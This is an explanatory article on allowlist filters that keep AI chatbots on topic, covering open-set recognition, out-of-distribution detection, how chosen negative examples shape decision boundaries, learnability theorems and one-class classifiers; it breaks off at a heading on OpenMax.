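# Open-set recognition and allowlist filters for AI: how a filter can represent everything that is not allowed

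## What an allowlist filter is and why its negative class has no natural sample

An allowlist filter is a program that admits an input only if it classifies the input as belonging to a stated allowed class, and rejects all other inputs. Companies put such filters in front of AI systems that they built for one job. For example, a tax-advice firm might run a chatbot on its website using a general-purpose language model, which can also write poems and debug programs. The firm pays for every answer, so it places a filter before the model to admit only tax questions. The filter should admit "Can I deduct the desk I bought for my home office?" and reject requests for a poem, a diagnosis or a Python script. Tax questions are the allowed class, and the negative class is everything else. Most of the difficulty of building the filter lies in representing the negative class.

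Allowlist filters meet a practical need. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues give an example in a post on keeping language models within their intended scope. Users of the website chatbot at Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, got past the instructions that were supposed to keep it on the subject of cars and had it write Python scripts at the dealer's expense.

### Permission or exclusion

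The opposite design is a denylist, which admits everything except the things on a list. A denylist for the tax chatbot would list poems, diagnoses and scripts, but would let through any other kind of request that nobody had thought to list.

Mozilla's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, shows both designs with a check that a number lies between zero and 10. The allowlist version accepts the input if it is at least 0 and at most 10, and otherwise rejects it. The denylist version rejects the input if it is below 0 or above 10, and otherwise accepts it. The two versions give the same results for numbers, but not for the word "banana". In JavaScript, which the example uses, all of these comparisons are false for a word that doesn't represent a number, so each version applies its default. The allowlist rejects "banana", and the denylist accepts it. Mozilla recommends the allowlist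 because it rejects values the developer never considered, which are the ones attackers look for. MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses has a separate entry for the denylist's failure, which covers protection mechanisms that rely on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included basing access on permission rather than exclusion among their eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They called it "fail-safe defaults" and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it ten years earlier. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes tends to allow access it should have blocked, which may go unnoticed in normal use. They also raised a deeper problem with preventing all unauthorised use, which is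 a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, the designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

Delcourt and colleagues apply the principle to language models. They argue that an organisation's purpose should set the limits of its chatbot, because there is no universal agreement on the full list of unacceptable uses.

In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber (2026) compared the two designs. They gave a language model a written list of either permitted or forbidden intents and had it screen messages for four assistants, which handled office work, Slack, banking and travel. The denylist caught 87.2% of the attacks but only 14.5% of the out-of-domain requests. More than half of the out-of-domain requests were sensible ones meant for one of the other three assistants, and a list of attacks has no entry for, say, a polite request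 to book a flight sent to a bank. The allowlist caught 83.3% of the out-of-domain requests, and 93.5% after the engineers reworded it based on its mistakes. The comparison somewhat favours the allowlist, because the team labelled the test messages using the same list that the filter read, but that hardly explains a gap of nearly 70 points.

### Lists and grammars that need no negatives

Many allowlists can be built without examples of what they exclude, because listing the allowed items also determines what is not allowed. The glossary entry *whitelist* (an older word for allowlist) from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a list of discrete entities, such as email addresses, port numbers or applications, that an organisation has authorised. A code sample in UT Austin's *perform whitelist validation wherever possible* accepts six names for Star Trek series and returns "Invalid Entry"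 for any other string.

A formal grammar does the same for classes too large to list. The pattern "two capital letters, then six digits" matches 676 million strings and rejects all others with certainty. Web developers write such patterns as regular expressions, or as schemas for structured data. A pattern like this would be enough if the tax firm wanted only a reference number from its customers.

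When users can type free text, no list or pattern covers all the ways they might ask about tax. Pal and colleagues formally divide the set of all possible queries into those to allow and those to block, and note that nobody can enumerate either part because language offers an "effectively unbounded space of expressions". The builder has to describe the allowed class in words or, more commonly in the research literature, collect examples of it and let a learning algorithm generalise from them.

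A learned filter has no default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. It computes a score for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and whether it rejects a strange input depends on where training happened to put the boundary. In the worst case, it rejects nothing. An algorithm that sees only tax questions, and is penalized only for rejecting them, can achieve a perfect training score by admitting everything. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the trivial solution to learning from one class. It notes that at least one neural method, Deep SVDD, reaches this solution if training runs too long, because the network ends up mapping every input, normal or not, to a single point. Training therefore needs some substitute for the inputs that are not allowed, even if it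 is only an assumption about how they are distributed.

### How much goes unsampled

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different strings of 20 tokens, the length of a fairly short sentence. A builder can collect thousands of negatives, or millions with some effort, but a million negatives cover only one in 10⁸⁸ of these strings.

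Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that customers are unlikely to type. But even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ plausible prompts, or a hundred trillion for each of the million negatives.

Size is only part of the problem, since tax questions are also too numerous to list. A few thousand of them can represent the class tolerably well because a random draw from the firm's logs reflects how often customers ask each kind. Requests about everything else have no such source. The definition of the class doesn't determine what proportion of a sample should be sonnets, chemistry homework or Finnish hockey results. The proportions depend on who sends requests, and a person who wants to get past the filter will choose a request for that purpose. Salehi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the whole field to the intractability of modelling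 all possible unknown distributions.

*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) groups classes by what is known about them in training, using terms adapted from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns. "Known known classes" have labelled examples and are the ones the system should recognise. "Known unknown classes" contain the negatives that the builder has collected. "Unknown unknown classes" are those about which training offers no information. If the tax firm gathers cooking questions as negatives, cooking becomes a known unknown. If nobody thought of hockey, it remains an unknown unknown, and collecting more cooking questions does not directly change that.

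### Three research fields

Machine-learning researchers have worked on this problem under several names, and three of them recur throughout the literature on filters.

Open-set recognition means sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting inputs from classes that never appeared in training. It drops ordinary classifiers' closed-set assumption that every input belongs to one of the training classes. If the tax firm trained a system to route income-tax, sales-tax and payroll questions to three specialists and to reject hockey questions, it would be doing open-set recognition. The field's founding formalisation adds a penalty, called open space risk, for assigning regions far from any training example to a known class.

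One-class classification trains a classifier only on examples of the allowed class, without sorting them into subclasses, and the classifier outputs whether a new input belongs to that class. Salehi and colleagues treat this as open-set recognition with one known class. Using a single class is a drawback when the allowed class has natural parts. Geng and colleagues report that combining several known classes discards the information that distinguishes them and leads to poor performance.

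Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and traces the field to the observation that deep networks classify inputs unlike their training data with unwarranted confidence. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) describe the chatbot version of this problem, in which a gate must decide whether a request is within an assistant's scope after learning only from in-scope examples.

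"Distribution" covers more than topic, however. Yang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where the class of the input is new, from covariate shift, where the input looks different but its class may be the same. The firm wants to admit a misspelled tax question full of slang, which is a covariate shift, and reject a hockey question written in the tidy prose of a typical customer, which is a semantic shift. A detector that responds to unfamiliar wording can easily do the reverse.

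The surveys disagree on how much open-set recognition differs from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Yang and colleagues hold that the two solve the same problem for classification, but that OOD detection covers a broader range of tasks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes them more sharply, saying that open-set recognition looks for new classes within the same domain, while OOD detection looks for any foreign data. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) treats the names as aliases with subtle differences in experimental setting.

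Those settings determine what "unknown" means in a reported result. Open-set experiments usually hold back some classes of one dataset, and OOD experiments usually bring in a second dataset. A standard experiment with handwritten digits trains on six of the ten and uses the other four to represent everything unknown. Yang and colleagues describe a detector for pictures that are not hotdogs. Researchers test it on photographs of steak, rice, cats and dogs, and assume that nobody will submit a sketch. Yang and colleagues remark that the open world of such experiments is usually not completely open.

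Openness measures how far the test classes outnumber the training classes. In the version that Geng and colleagues recommend, a task with K training classes and N test classes has openness 1 − √(2K / (K + N)), so zero means a closed problem. The digit exercise, with six training classes and ten test classes, has an openness of 0.13, so a good result on it is a result on a nearly closed problem. A filter with one allowed class that faces a thousand kinds of request, including the allowed one, has an openness of 0.96, and the value approaches 1 as the number of kinds grows.

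Classification with a reject option differs from open-set recognition because it still assumes that one of the known classes is right. The classifier abstains only when it cannot tell known classes apart, as with a question that might concern income tax or payroll tax. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, explain why low confidence is a poor way to detect unknown inputs. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. It can therefore assign an input to a class with high confidence even when the input is far from all the training data.

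### Error rates and the word "positive"

A filter can err by admitting an input that is not allowed, called a false accept, or by blocking an allowed input, called a false reject.

Many text filters first turn the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to it so that similar texts lie close together. Two questions about mileage deductions get similar lists even if they share few words. The filter then computes a score, such as the request's distance from known tax questions, and compares it with a threshold, the cut-off beyond which it rejects the request. A stricter threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Choosing the threshold well would require examples of both allowed and disallowed requests, but Mahdavi and Carvalho observe that builders must choose it using only knowledge of the known classes.

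Researchers often avoid the choice by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector scores a random negative as more suspicious than a random allowed input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The random negative is drawn from whatever negatives the researcher sampled.

AUROC stays the same whichever class a paper calls "positive". Most other figures do not, and the papers disagree. Yang and colleagues count the normal class as positive, so a false positive in their sense is a false accept. Pal and colleagues count "block" as positive, so their false positive is a false reject. The popular figure FPR@95, the false-positive rate at a threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, changes its meaning completely:

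| Class called positive | Where the threshold sits | What FPR@95 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed inputs | 95% of allowed inputs pass | Share of negatives admitted |
| Everything else | 95% of negatives fail | Share of allowed inputs blocked |

In one experiment, Shaheen and Mendelson report an average AUROC of 0.916 and an FPR@95 of 0.390 across twelve pairs of datasets. Their list of metrics specifies the out-of-scope class as positive for AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) but doesn't specify the positive class for FPR@95. If it is the out-of-scope class, a filter that catches 95% of out-of-scope requests also blocks 39% of legitimate ones, and the tax firm would lose customers. If it is the legitimate class, a filter that passes 95% of legitimate requests also lets in 39% of out-of-scope ones, and the firm would lose money. Few firms would accept either error rate, even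 with an average AUROC above 0.9.

From here on, FPR@95 means the share of allowed inputs that a filter blocks when its threshold catches 95% of the negatives.

Denylist filters have the reverse problem. Their builders can collect examples of what they forbid, but the harmless class has no boundary. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that screens prompts and replies for attacks, mainly in Russian. Its AUROC reaches 0.985 on one Russian test set. Under a single decision rule, it wrongly flags 1.6% of the harmless texts in a set of clean requests and 56.3% of those in a set of replies. Part of that gap may come from the difference between requests and replies, but the first rate is still a poor guide to the second. Pal and colleagues at Uber saw a milder version of this problem. When they added a denylist to their refined allowlist, the share of legitimate messages that the filter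 blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

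## How the choice of negatives decides where the boundary falls

The simplest way to represent everything that is not allowed is with negatives, which are examples the builder labels as not allowed. The tax firm might gather ten thousand tax questions and ten thousand other requests, then have a learning algorithm find a rule that separates them. The boundary depends on the negatives as much as on the tax questions. If the firm replaces the negatives, the filter will admit and reject different requests, even though the definition of a tax question hasn't changed.

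### The density-ratio rule

Write p(x) for the density of the allowed examples at an input x, which measures how thickly they cluster there, and q(x) for the density of the sampled negatives. Write π for the negatives' share of the training set (a proportion here, not 3.14). Near x, the training set contains allowed examples and negatives in the proportion (1 − π)p(x) to πq(x). A classifier makes the fewest errors if it accepts x wherever the allowed examples outnumber the negatives, which happens when

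p(x) / q(x) > π / (1 − π)

With equal shares, the right-hand side is 1, and the ideal filter accepts x when p(x) is greater than q(x). If a false accept costs the firm k times as much as a false reject, the right-hand side is multiplied by k.

The filter learns how allowed requests compare with q, because the formula has no separate term for "tax question". If the firm takes all its negatives from a cooking forum, words such as "deduct" and "invoice" count towards acceptance, and words such as "simmer" count against it. A request for a Python script that adds up invoices will then probably be admitted, because it contains accounting words and no cooking words.

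Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that several detectors with different designs have the same ideal ranking of inputs as this plain two-class classifier. They also trained such a classifier. The allowed class was CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the negatives came from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. With the threshold set to pass 95% of the allowed images, the filter admitted 0.00% of the OpenImages pictures held back for testing, 6% of pictures of house numbers, and 84% of the pictures in CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of object.

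The likely reason is that both CIFAR sets come from the same older collection of tiny web images. A classifier can separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages partly by recognising the source, but relying on the source makes CIFAR-100 look like CIFAR-10. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports more generally that the features that separate allowed data from one outlier dataset often fail to separate it from another.

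### One allowed class, four boundaries

An example in which each input is a single number shows how far the choice of negatives can move the boundary. The allowed inputs follow the normal distribution N(0,1), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the training set is allowed inputs and half is negatives.

If the negatives follow N(4,1), the ratio p(x)/q(x) is e^(8 − 4x), which exceeds 1 when x is below 2, so the boundary lies halfway between the two means. But the rule has no lower limit, so it accepts even x = −1000, which is a thousand standard deviations from the centre of the allowed class. The ratio there is e^4008, a far more confident acceptance than for a typical allowed input at 0, because −1000 is even less likely under the negative distribution than under the allowed one.

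Adding more of the same negatives barely helps. If these negatives make up 99% of the training set, the boundary moves from 2 to about 0.85. The filter then blocks about a fifth of the allowed inputs and still accepts −1000.

Suppose instead that the builder spreads the negatives uniformly over the interval from −10 to 10. Their density there is 0.05, and p(x) exceeds it only when x is within about 2.04 of zero. The filter now has a boundary on both sides. But beyond ±10, q(x) is zero while p(x) is still slightly positive, so the ratio is infinite and the ideal rule accepts again.

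| Negatives | Inputs that the ideal rule accepts | Allowed inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) | Below 2 | 2.3% |
| N(1,1) | Below 0.5 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | Between −2.04 and 2.04, and beyond ±10 | 4.2% |
| Uniform from −1000 to 1000 | Between −3.66 and 3.66, and beyond ±1000 | 0.03% |

Negatives that resemble the allowed class pull the boundary into the middle of that class, as the N(1,1) row shows. The same might happen if the tax firm used general accounting questions as negatives.

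The last row shows that spreading the same number of negatives over a wider interval enlarges the accepted region. The interval is a hundred times as wide, so the negatives are a hundred times sparser near zero. To bring the boundary back to 2.04, the builder would need a hundred negatives for each allowed example.

### Choosing a reference distribution

Researchers in anomaly detection often have no examples of anomalies, so they have long invented some to train against. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows what this practice computes. It starts from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated", meaning that they fall where normal data are sparse. It measures sparseness by the density of the normal data relative to a chosen reference distribution, μ. An input is anomalous if this relative density is at or below a threshold ρ.

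They then proved that finding the anomalous region is the same problem as classifying normal data against samples from μ, when normal data make up 1/(1 + ρ) of the total. This is the same density-ratio rule, with μ in place of q and ρ equal to π/(1 − π). They also built a form of support vector machine that, under mild conditions, provably converges on the right region as the number of samples grows.

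The proof justifies artificial negatives, but it also shows how much the choice of negatives matters. As Steinwart and colleagues emphasise, μ and ρ together define what an anomaly is. Many common methods implicitly use a uniform reference distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues later made the same point about density estimation, observing that a detector that rejects inputs with low p(x) ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise would. A builder who fits such a detector using only allowed examples has therefore still chosen a q, namely the uniform distribution.

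With a known reference distribution μ, the builder can also test a detector without real anomalies, by measuring how many normal inputs it rejects and how many samples from μ it accepts. Steinwart and colleagues did this with 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer. They summarised each hour in 12 numbers, such as the count of sessions, and used uniformly random points as the negatives. Their classifier did better than a standard one-class method at nearly all thresholds. But the test compared real traffic with random points, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier catches intrusions.

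They note that when inputs have true labels the builder cannot see, as with undetected intrusions, the right μ is the distribution of the intrusions, which the builder has to guess. A detector can be nearly perfect against the guessed μ and still be poor at finding real intrusions. The tax firm is in this position because each request either is or isn't about tax, whatever distribution the firm picks for its negatives.

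### Why uniform negatives fail in high dimension

A uniform distribution seems a neutral choice for generating negatives, since it favours no region. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, used it to tune a method that draws a closed boundary around the allowed examples. Two settings control how tightly the boundary fits, and allowed examples alone are not enough to choose both, because a boundary around the whole space would reject none of them. Tax and Duin scattered artificial outliers uniformly in and around the allowed data, and used the share that fell inside the boundary to estimate how much space it enclosed. They chose the settings that gave the lowest average of this share and the share of allowed examples rejected.

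The method needs some negatives to fall inside the allowed region, but in high dimensions almost none do. Suppose the allowed class is a ball that just fits inside a cube, and the negatives are spread uniformly through the cube. In two dimensions, the ball is a circle that covers 79% of the square. In 10 dimensions, it fills about 0.25% of the cube, so a million negatives put about 2,500 points inside it. In 20 dimensions, the expected number of points inside drops to 0.025. In 100 dimensions, the ball fills about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of the cube, and no feasible sample would include a point inside it. Text embeddings commonly have several hundred dimensions or more.

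Tax and Duin reduced the problem by generating outliers in a ball instead of a box, which wastes fewer points in the corners. They drew points from a normal distribution, kept their directions and rescaled their distances from the centre. But the points still crowd towards the surface. In 100 dimensions, half of them lie in the outermost 0.7% of the radius.

In their experiment with image textures, the allowed class was square patches of 256 pixels from one texture. They compressed each patch to fewer features and trained on 400 patches and 100,000 artificial outliers. They then tested the boundary on patches of a different texture, which served as real outliers.

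| Features | Region of artificial outliers | Allowed patches rejected | Artificial outliers accepted | Real outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Ball | 4.9% | 0.00% | 42% |
| 35 | Ball | 3.0% | 1.4% | 40% |
| 12 | Ball | 6.5% | 5.0% | 16% |
| 12 | Box | 1.6% | 0.01% | 51% |

With 160 features, the filter rejected all of its artificial outliers but accepted 42% of the real ones. No artificial outlier landed close enough to the allowed patches to push the boundary inwards, so the tuning procedure chose a very loose fit. Tax and Duin conclude that the method is feasible up to about 30 dimensions. It also failed on another pair of textures, which had few enough features for the volume estimate to work. There the boundary accepted about 10% of the artificial outliers and 99% of the real ones, because the second texture lay inside the region occupied by the first, and uniformly distributed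 outliers can't reveal that overlap.

An infinite supply of uniform negatives would fix the shortage of samples but still leave the boundary loose, because the ideal boundary is itself loose. In a 100-dimensional version of the earlier example, each coordinate of an allowed input follows N(0,1), and negatives are uniform from −10 to 10 in every coordinate. Nearly all allowed inputs then lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre, but the ideal rule accepts everything out to about 20.4. The accepted ball has about 10³¹ times the volume of a ball of radius 10.

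For text, the equivalent of uniform noise is a string of tokens picked at random. A filter can separate tax questions from such strings perfectly just by recognising English, but it would then admit a question about hockey.

Builders therefore have to trade coverage of the whole input space against dense sampling near the allowed class. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a q that covers the whole space, so that the ratio is defined for every input. But a finite sample spread that widely has too few points near the allowed class to place the boundary well, and concentrating the sample there leaves the rest of the space empty.

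### What learning theory rules out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated when an algorithm could do without negatives in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Their learner trains only on allowed examples and is then tested on a mixture of allowed inputs and negatives. The problem counts as learnable if, as the training sample grows, the learner's average error approaches the lowest error that any available rule can achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of allowed and negative distributions in a stated family.

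If the family contains every possible pair, the problem is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all available rules divide the inputs in the same way. This is because negatives can overlap with allowed inputs, and when they do, no rule can accept every allowed input and reject every negative. The best compromise depends on how common the negatives are and where they fall, and a sample of allowed inputs shows neither.

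Fang, Li and colleagues prove a second impossibility theorem, which shows that the problem can remain unlearnable even for the family of all pairs that never overlap. The theorem applies when the available rules have a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how varied their patterns of acceptance and rejection can be), have no limit on how many inputs they can accept, and, for every input, include at least one rule that rejects it. Ordinary neural networks typically meet these conditions. For fully connected networks, the problem in this family is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and then only with a large enough network. Similar results hold when AUROC replaces the error rate.

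Text of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so the guarantee applies, but it is of little use to the tax firm. A filter can achieve it by storing the sample as a list, accepting every input on the list and rejecting all others. The false rejects disappear only when the list contains nearly every question that customers will ask.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the second theorem. They showed that learning without overlap is still impossible in general, even with no limits on the available rules and a necessary sample size that can depend on the distribution. Their proof uses the fact that infinitely many pairs of allowed and negative distributions fit any finite sample. For example, allowed inputs might be scattered between 0 and 1, while the negatives all sit at one point where no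 allowed input occurs. Any point missing from the sample could be that point. If the learner accepts the gaps between its examples, it may admit every negative, and if it rejects them, it blocks most allowed inputs. When half of the test inputs are negatives, no rule can guarantee an expected error below 25% across all such cases.

This example also disproved Fang and his co-authors' 2022 conjecture that the problem is learnable whenever a perfect rule exists and the available rules are simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

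### Conditions that make learning possible

Both groups also give positive results, and each one adds an assumption about the negatives or about the shape of the allowed class.

The easiest assumption to picture is a gap, with every negative farther than a known distance τ from every allowed input. The learner can then accept everything within τ of a training example. It never admits a negative, and it rejects fewer allowed inputs as the examples fill the allowed region. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a builder can fix a sufficient sample size in advance if the allowed region also has a known maximum width, but that sample may be enormous. If the allowed inputs fill a ball of radius 2τ in 100 dimensions, covering it takes at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, balls of radius τ. Real data usually occupy a much thinner part of the space, so they need fewer examples. But the firm cannot check the gap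 using tax questions alone, because the gap depends on where the negatives are. A customer can also close it by wording another request like a tax question.

Learning is also possible without a gap if the two classes don't overlap and the density of at least one of them is smooth, meaning it changes no faster than a known rate. Few inputs of that class can then lie right beside the other. In two or more dimensions, it is not enough for the allowed region to be convex, meaning without dents or holes. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a disc with nearly all of its allowed inputs exactly on the rim. Connecting any finite number of examples with straight lines leaves nearly all of the rim outside the resulting shape.

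Fang, Li and colleagues prove that learning is possible under another condition, but their theorem assumes a lot. The allowed inputs and the negatives together must cover a known reference distribution with a density that stays between fixed limits, and some available rule must separate them perfectly. Any part of the covered region without allowed inputs must then contain negatives at a known minimum density, so a builder who knows that the condition holds already knows roughly where the negatives are. Fang, Li and colleagues leave open whether learning is feasible when negatives closely resemble allowed inputs.

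Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. That is plausible for benchmarks, where researchers pick the outliers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) states that if the negatives are unrestricted, no finite training procedure can guarantee detecting all of them.

*Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) contains an earlier result that looks more encouraging, which they describe as the first bound on generalisation error for open-set recognition. With n training examples, the gap between their learned classifier and the best available one shrinks at close to the rate 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary classification. Their method generates auxiliary points, estimates the density of the known classes at each one, and trains the classifier to label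 those in empty regions "unknown".

The bound relies on several assumptions. The input space must be closed and bounded, the auxiliary distribution must cover the known classes, and the ratio between the two densities must belong to a particular family of smooth functions. Most importantly, the available rules must be able to separate known from unknown inputs perfectly over the entire space.

Without that last assumption, Fang, Lu and colleagues can prove only a weaker bound, which contains a term for the mismatch between the real unknown inputs and the auxiliary ones. Collecting more training data doesn't reduce this term, and nobody can measure it without a sample of the real unknowns. By default, their practical algorithm draws the auxiliary points uniformly in the feature space of a neural network, three for each training example, so the dimension problem applies here too.

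### Where neither sample has data

The density-ratio rule describes a classifier trained on unlimited data, but a real training set has no positives or negatives in most of the input space. Ten thousand draws from N(0,1) rarely go beyond ±4, so a model that accepts −1000 is extrapolating from data between −4 and 8, and its output at −1000 doesn't affect the training error.

The ideal rule does not predict how trained models behave in such places. With negatives uniform from −10 to 10, it accepts x = 15 because p(15), about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁰, is greater than the negatives' density of zero, a difference that no sample could reveal. Practical models would usually reject x = 15. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, does so because that example is a negative near 10. A logistic regression on x and x² does so because the score it fitted between −10 and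 10 keeps falling outside that range.

The same models accept −1000 when the negatives come from N(4,1). The closest training example is then an allowed one, and the linear model's score for "allowed" keeps rising as the input moves away from the negatives. A third kind of model scores each input by its similarity to the training examples, which fades to zero with distance. At −1000 all the similarities are practically zero, so the decision depends on a constant that was fitted to training data far from −1000.

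A model's inductive bias is its tendency to extend a pattern in one way rather than another when the training data allow both. If the tax firm's training examples include no hockey questions, whether its filter accepts one depends on which features the network used to separate tax questions from the negatives it did see. Retraining the network on the same examples from a different random start can change the result.

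## Closed regions drawn around the allowed data

A builder who distrusts every available sample of negatives can use only the allowed examples and require the accepted region to be closed around them. Such a filter rejects any input at −1000, regardless of what it is, because that point is far from all the training data. These methods differ mainly in how they measure distance and in which space they measure it.

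### Open space risk

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, turned this requirement into a quantity that a learning algorithm can minimise. They define open space as the space far from known data, where they argue that a classifier has no good basis for applying a label. Open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies there:

open space risk = accepted volume in open space / total accepted volume

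A filter that accepts only the neighbourhood of its examples has a low risk, and one that accepts mostly empty space has a risk near 1. Minimising this risk alone would favour a filter that admits almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising a sum:

open space risk + λ × training error

The constant λ sets how much open space the builder will tolerate to get more of the training examples right.

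Their main target was the ordinary support vector machine, which accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. If the training data fit inside a ball of radius r, the open space risk over the accepted half of a larger ball of radius R is about 1 − (r/R)^d in d dimensions. For d = 2 and R = 10r, the risk is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as R grows.

Their own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. They put the slab's risk at zero because the share of a ball that the slab fills shrinks toward zero as the ball grows. But their definition divides by the accepted volume, not the volume of the ball, so the slab's risk still tends to 1 because the slab extends forever between its planes.

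Even with a closed region, the builder must decide where "far" begins. Suppose everything within distance 1 of the centre of the allowed data counts as near, and the filter accepts everything within 1.1. The filter's open space risk is then 17% in two dimensions and 99.99% in 100. Open space risk also weights equal volumes equally, which amounts to choosing a uniform reference distribution for the negatives. A filter can therefore have a low open space risk and still admit many of the off-topic requests people send.

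### The one-class support vector machine

The one-class support vector machine is older than this definition. It closes the region with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Using a kernel amounts to mapping each input x to a point Φ(x) in another space, where the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(y) equals k(x, y).

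Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, start from a number ν between 0 and 1 that the builder fixes in advance. They look for a simple region that a new allowed input will fall outside with a probability of at most ν. To find it, their method separates the mapped examples from the origin with a plane, by as wide a margin as possible. For m examples, it solves this problem:

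minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νm)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w is the direction perpendicular to the plane, ρ sets the plane's distance from the origin, and ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of the plane. The filter accepts x if w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ.

The origin represents everything else, which is reasonable with a Gaussian kernel. In the solution, w·Φ(x) is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and some of the training examples, called support vectors. For an input far from all of them, the sum is close to zero, its value at the origin, while ρ is positive. The filter therefore rejects −1000 and anything else far enough away. A linear kernel does not ensure this because, as Scheirer and colleagues point out, a linear one-class machine still accepts a half-space.

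scikit-learn's *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM*, a reference page for a widely used software library, describes ν as an upper bound on the fraction of training errors and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors. If the tax firm trains on 10,000 questions with ν = 0.05, at most 500 of them end up outside the boundary, and at least 500 are support vectors. Both figures count tax questions. ν puts no limit on the share of hockey questions that get in.

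That share depends heavily on γ, which controls how quickly similarity fades. If γ is very large, the boundary becomes a separate bubble around each training question, and the filter blocks nearly every new tax question, even though at most 5% of the training questions lie outside. If γ is very small, the boundary is loose and can let in questions on other subjects. Scheirer and colleagues report that builders often chose such settings ad hoc and overfitted the training data, which they think is one reason the method never became popular in computer vision. They also object to the common practice of searching for the settings that best exclude a dataset's negative examples and still calling the result a one-class method.

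### Support vector data description

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, draw a sphere instead of a plane. This is the closed boundary whose settings they had tuned with artificial outliers in 2001. A good description, in their words, covers all the target data but "includes no superfluous space", so they look for the smallest sphere that holds most of the examples. Chang, Lee and Lin write the problem as follows:

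minimise R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The sphere has centre a and radius R, and ξᵢ measures how far example i lies outside it. The filter rejects x if ‖Φ(x) − a‖² > R². Without a kernel, the accepted region is a ball in the original space. With a Gaussian kernel, its boundary can bend around the data and split into several pieces.

C is the penalty for leaving an example outside the sphere. In an equivalent form of the problem, each example has a weight between 0 and C, and the weights add up to 1. Every example outside the sphere has the full weight C, so there can be at most 1/C of them. If the tax firm will accept leaving out 500 of its 10,000 questions, it sets C to 0.002. This value equals 1/(νm), and with a Gaussian kernel the two methods then produce the same filter. This happens because Φ(x) always has length 1 under this kernel, so the mapped inputs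 lie on the surface of a sphere, and a plane and a second sphere can cut off the same cap.

Tax and Duin's method can also use negatives to tighten the boundary, if the builder has any.

### Distance scores

Many later detectors skip the optimisation and accept an input if a distance, usually between embeddings, is below a threshold. A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance from the new input to its closest training example, or to its k-th closest. With k = 1, the accepted region consists of balls of equal radius, one around each training example. The method assumes little about the shape of the allowed class, but with k = 1, a single hockey question included in the tax sample by mistake makes the filter accept similar hockey questions.

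The Mahalanobis distance summarises each class by its mean and allows for some features varying more than others. If e(x) is the embedding of x, μ_c the mean of class c and Σ the covariance matrix of the features, the score is

D²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the mean along the first has D² = 25, and an input 5 units away along the second has D² = 0.25. The filter accepts inputs inside an ellipsoid around each mean. D² is less sensitive to one stray example, but an ellipsoid fits badly if the class has several separate clusters.

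### OpenMax

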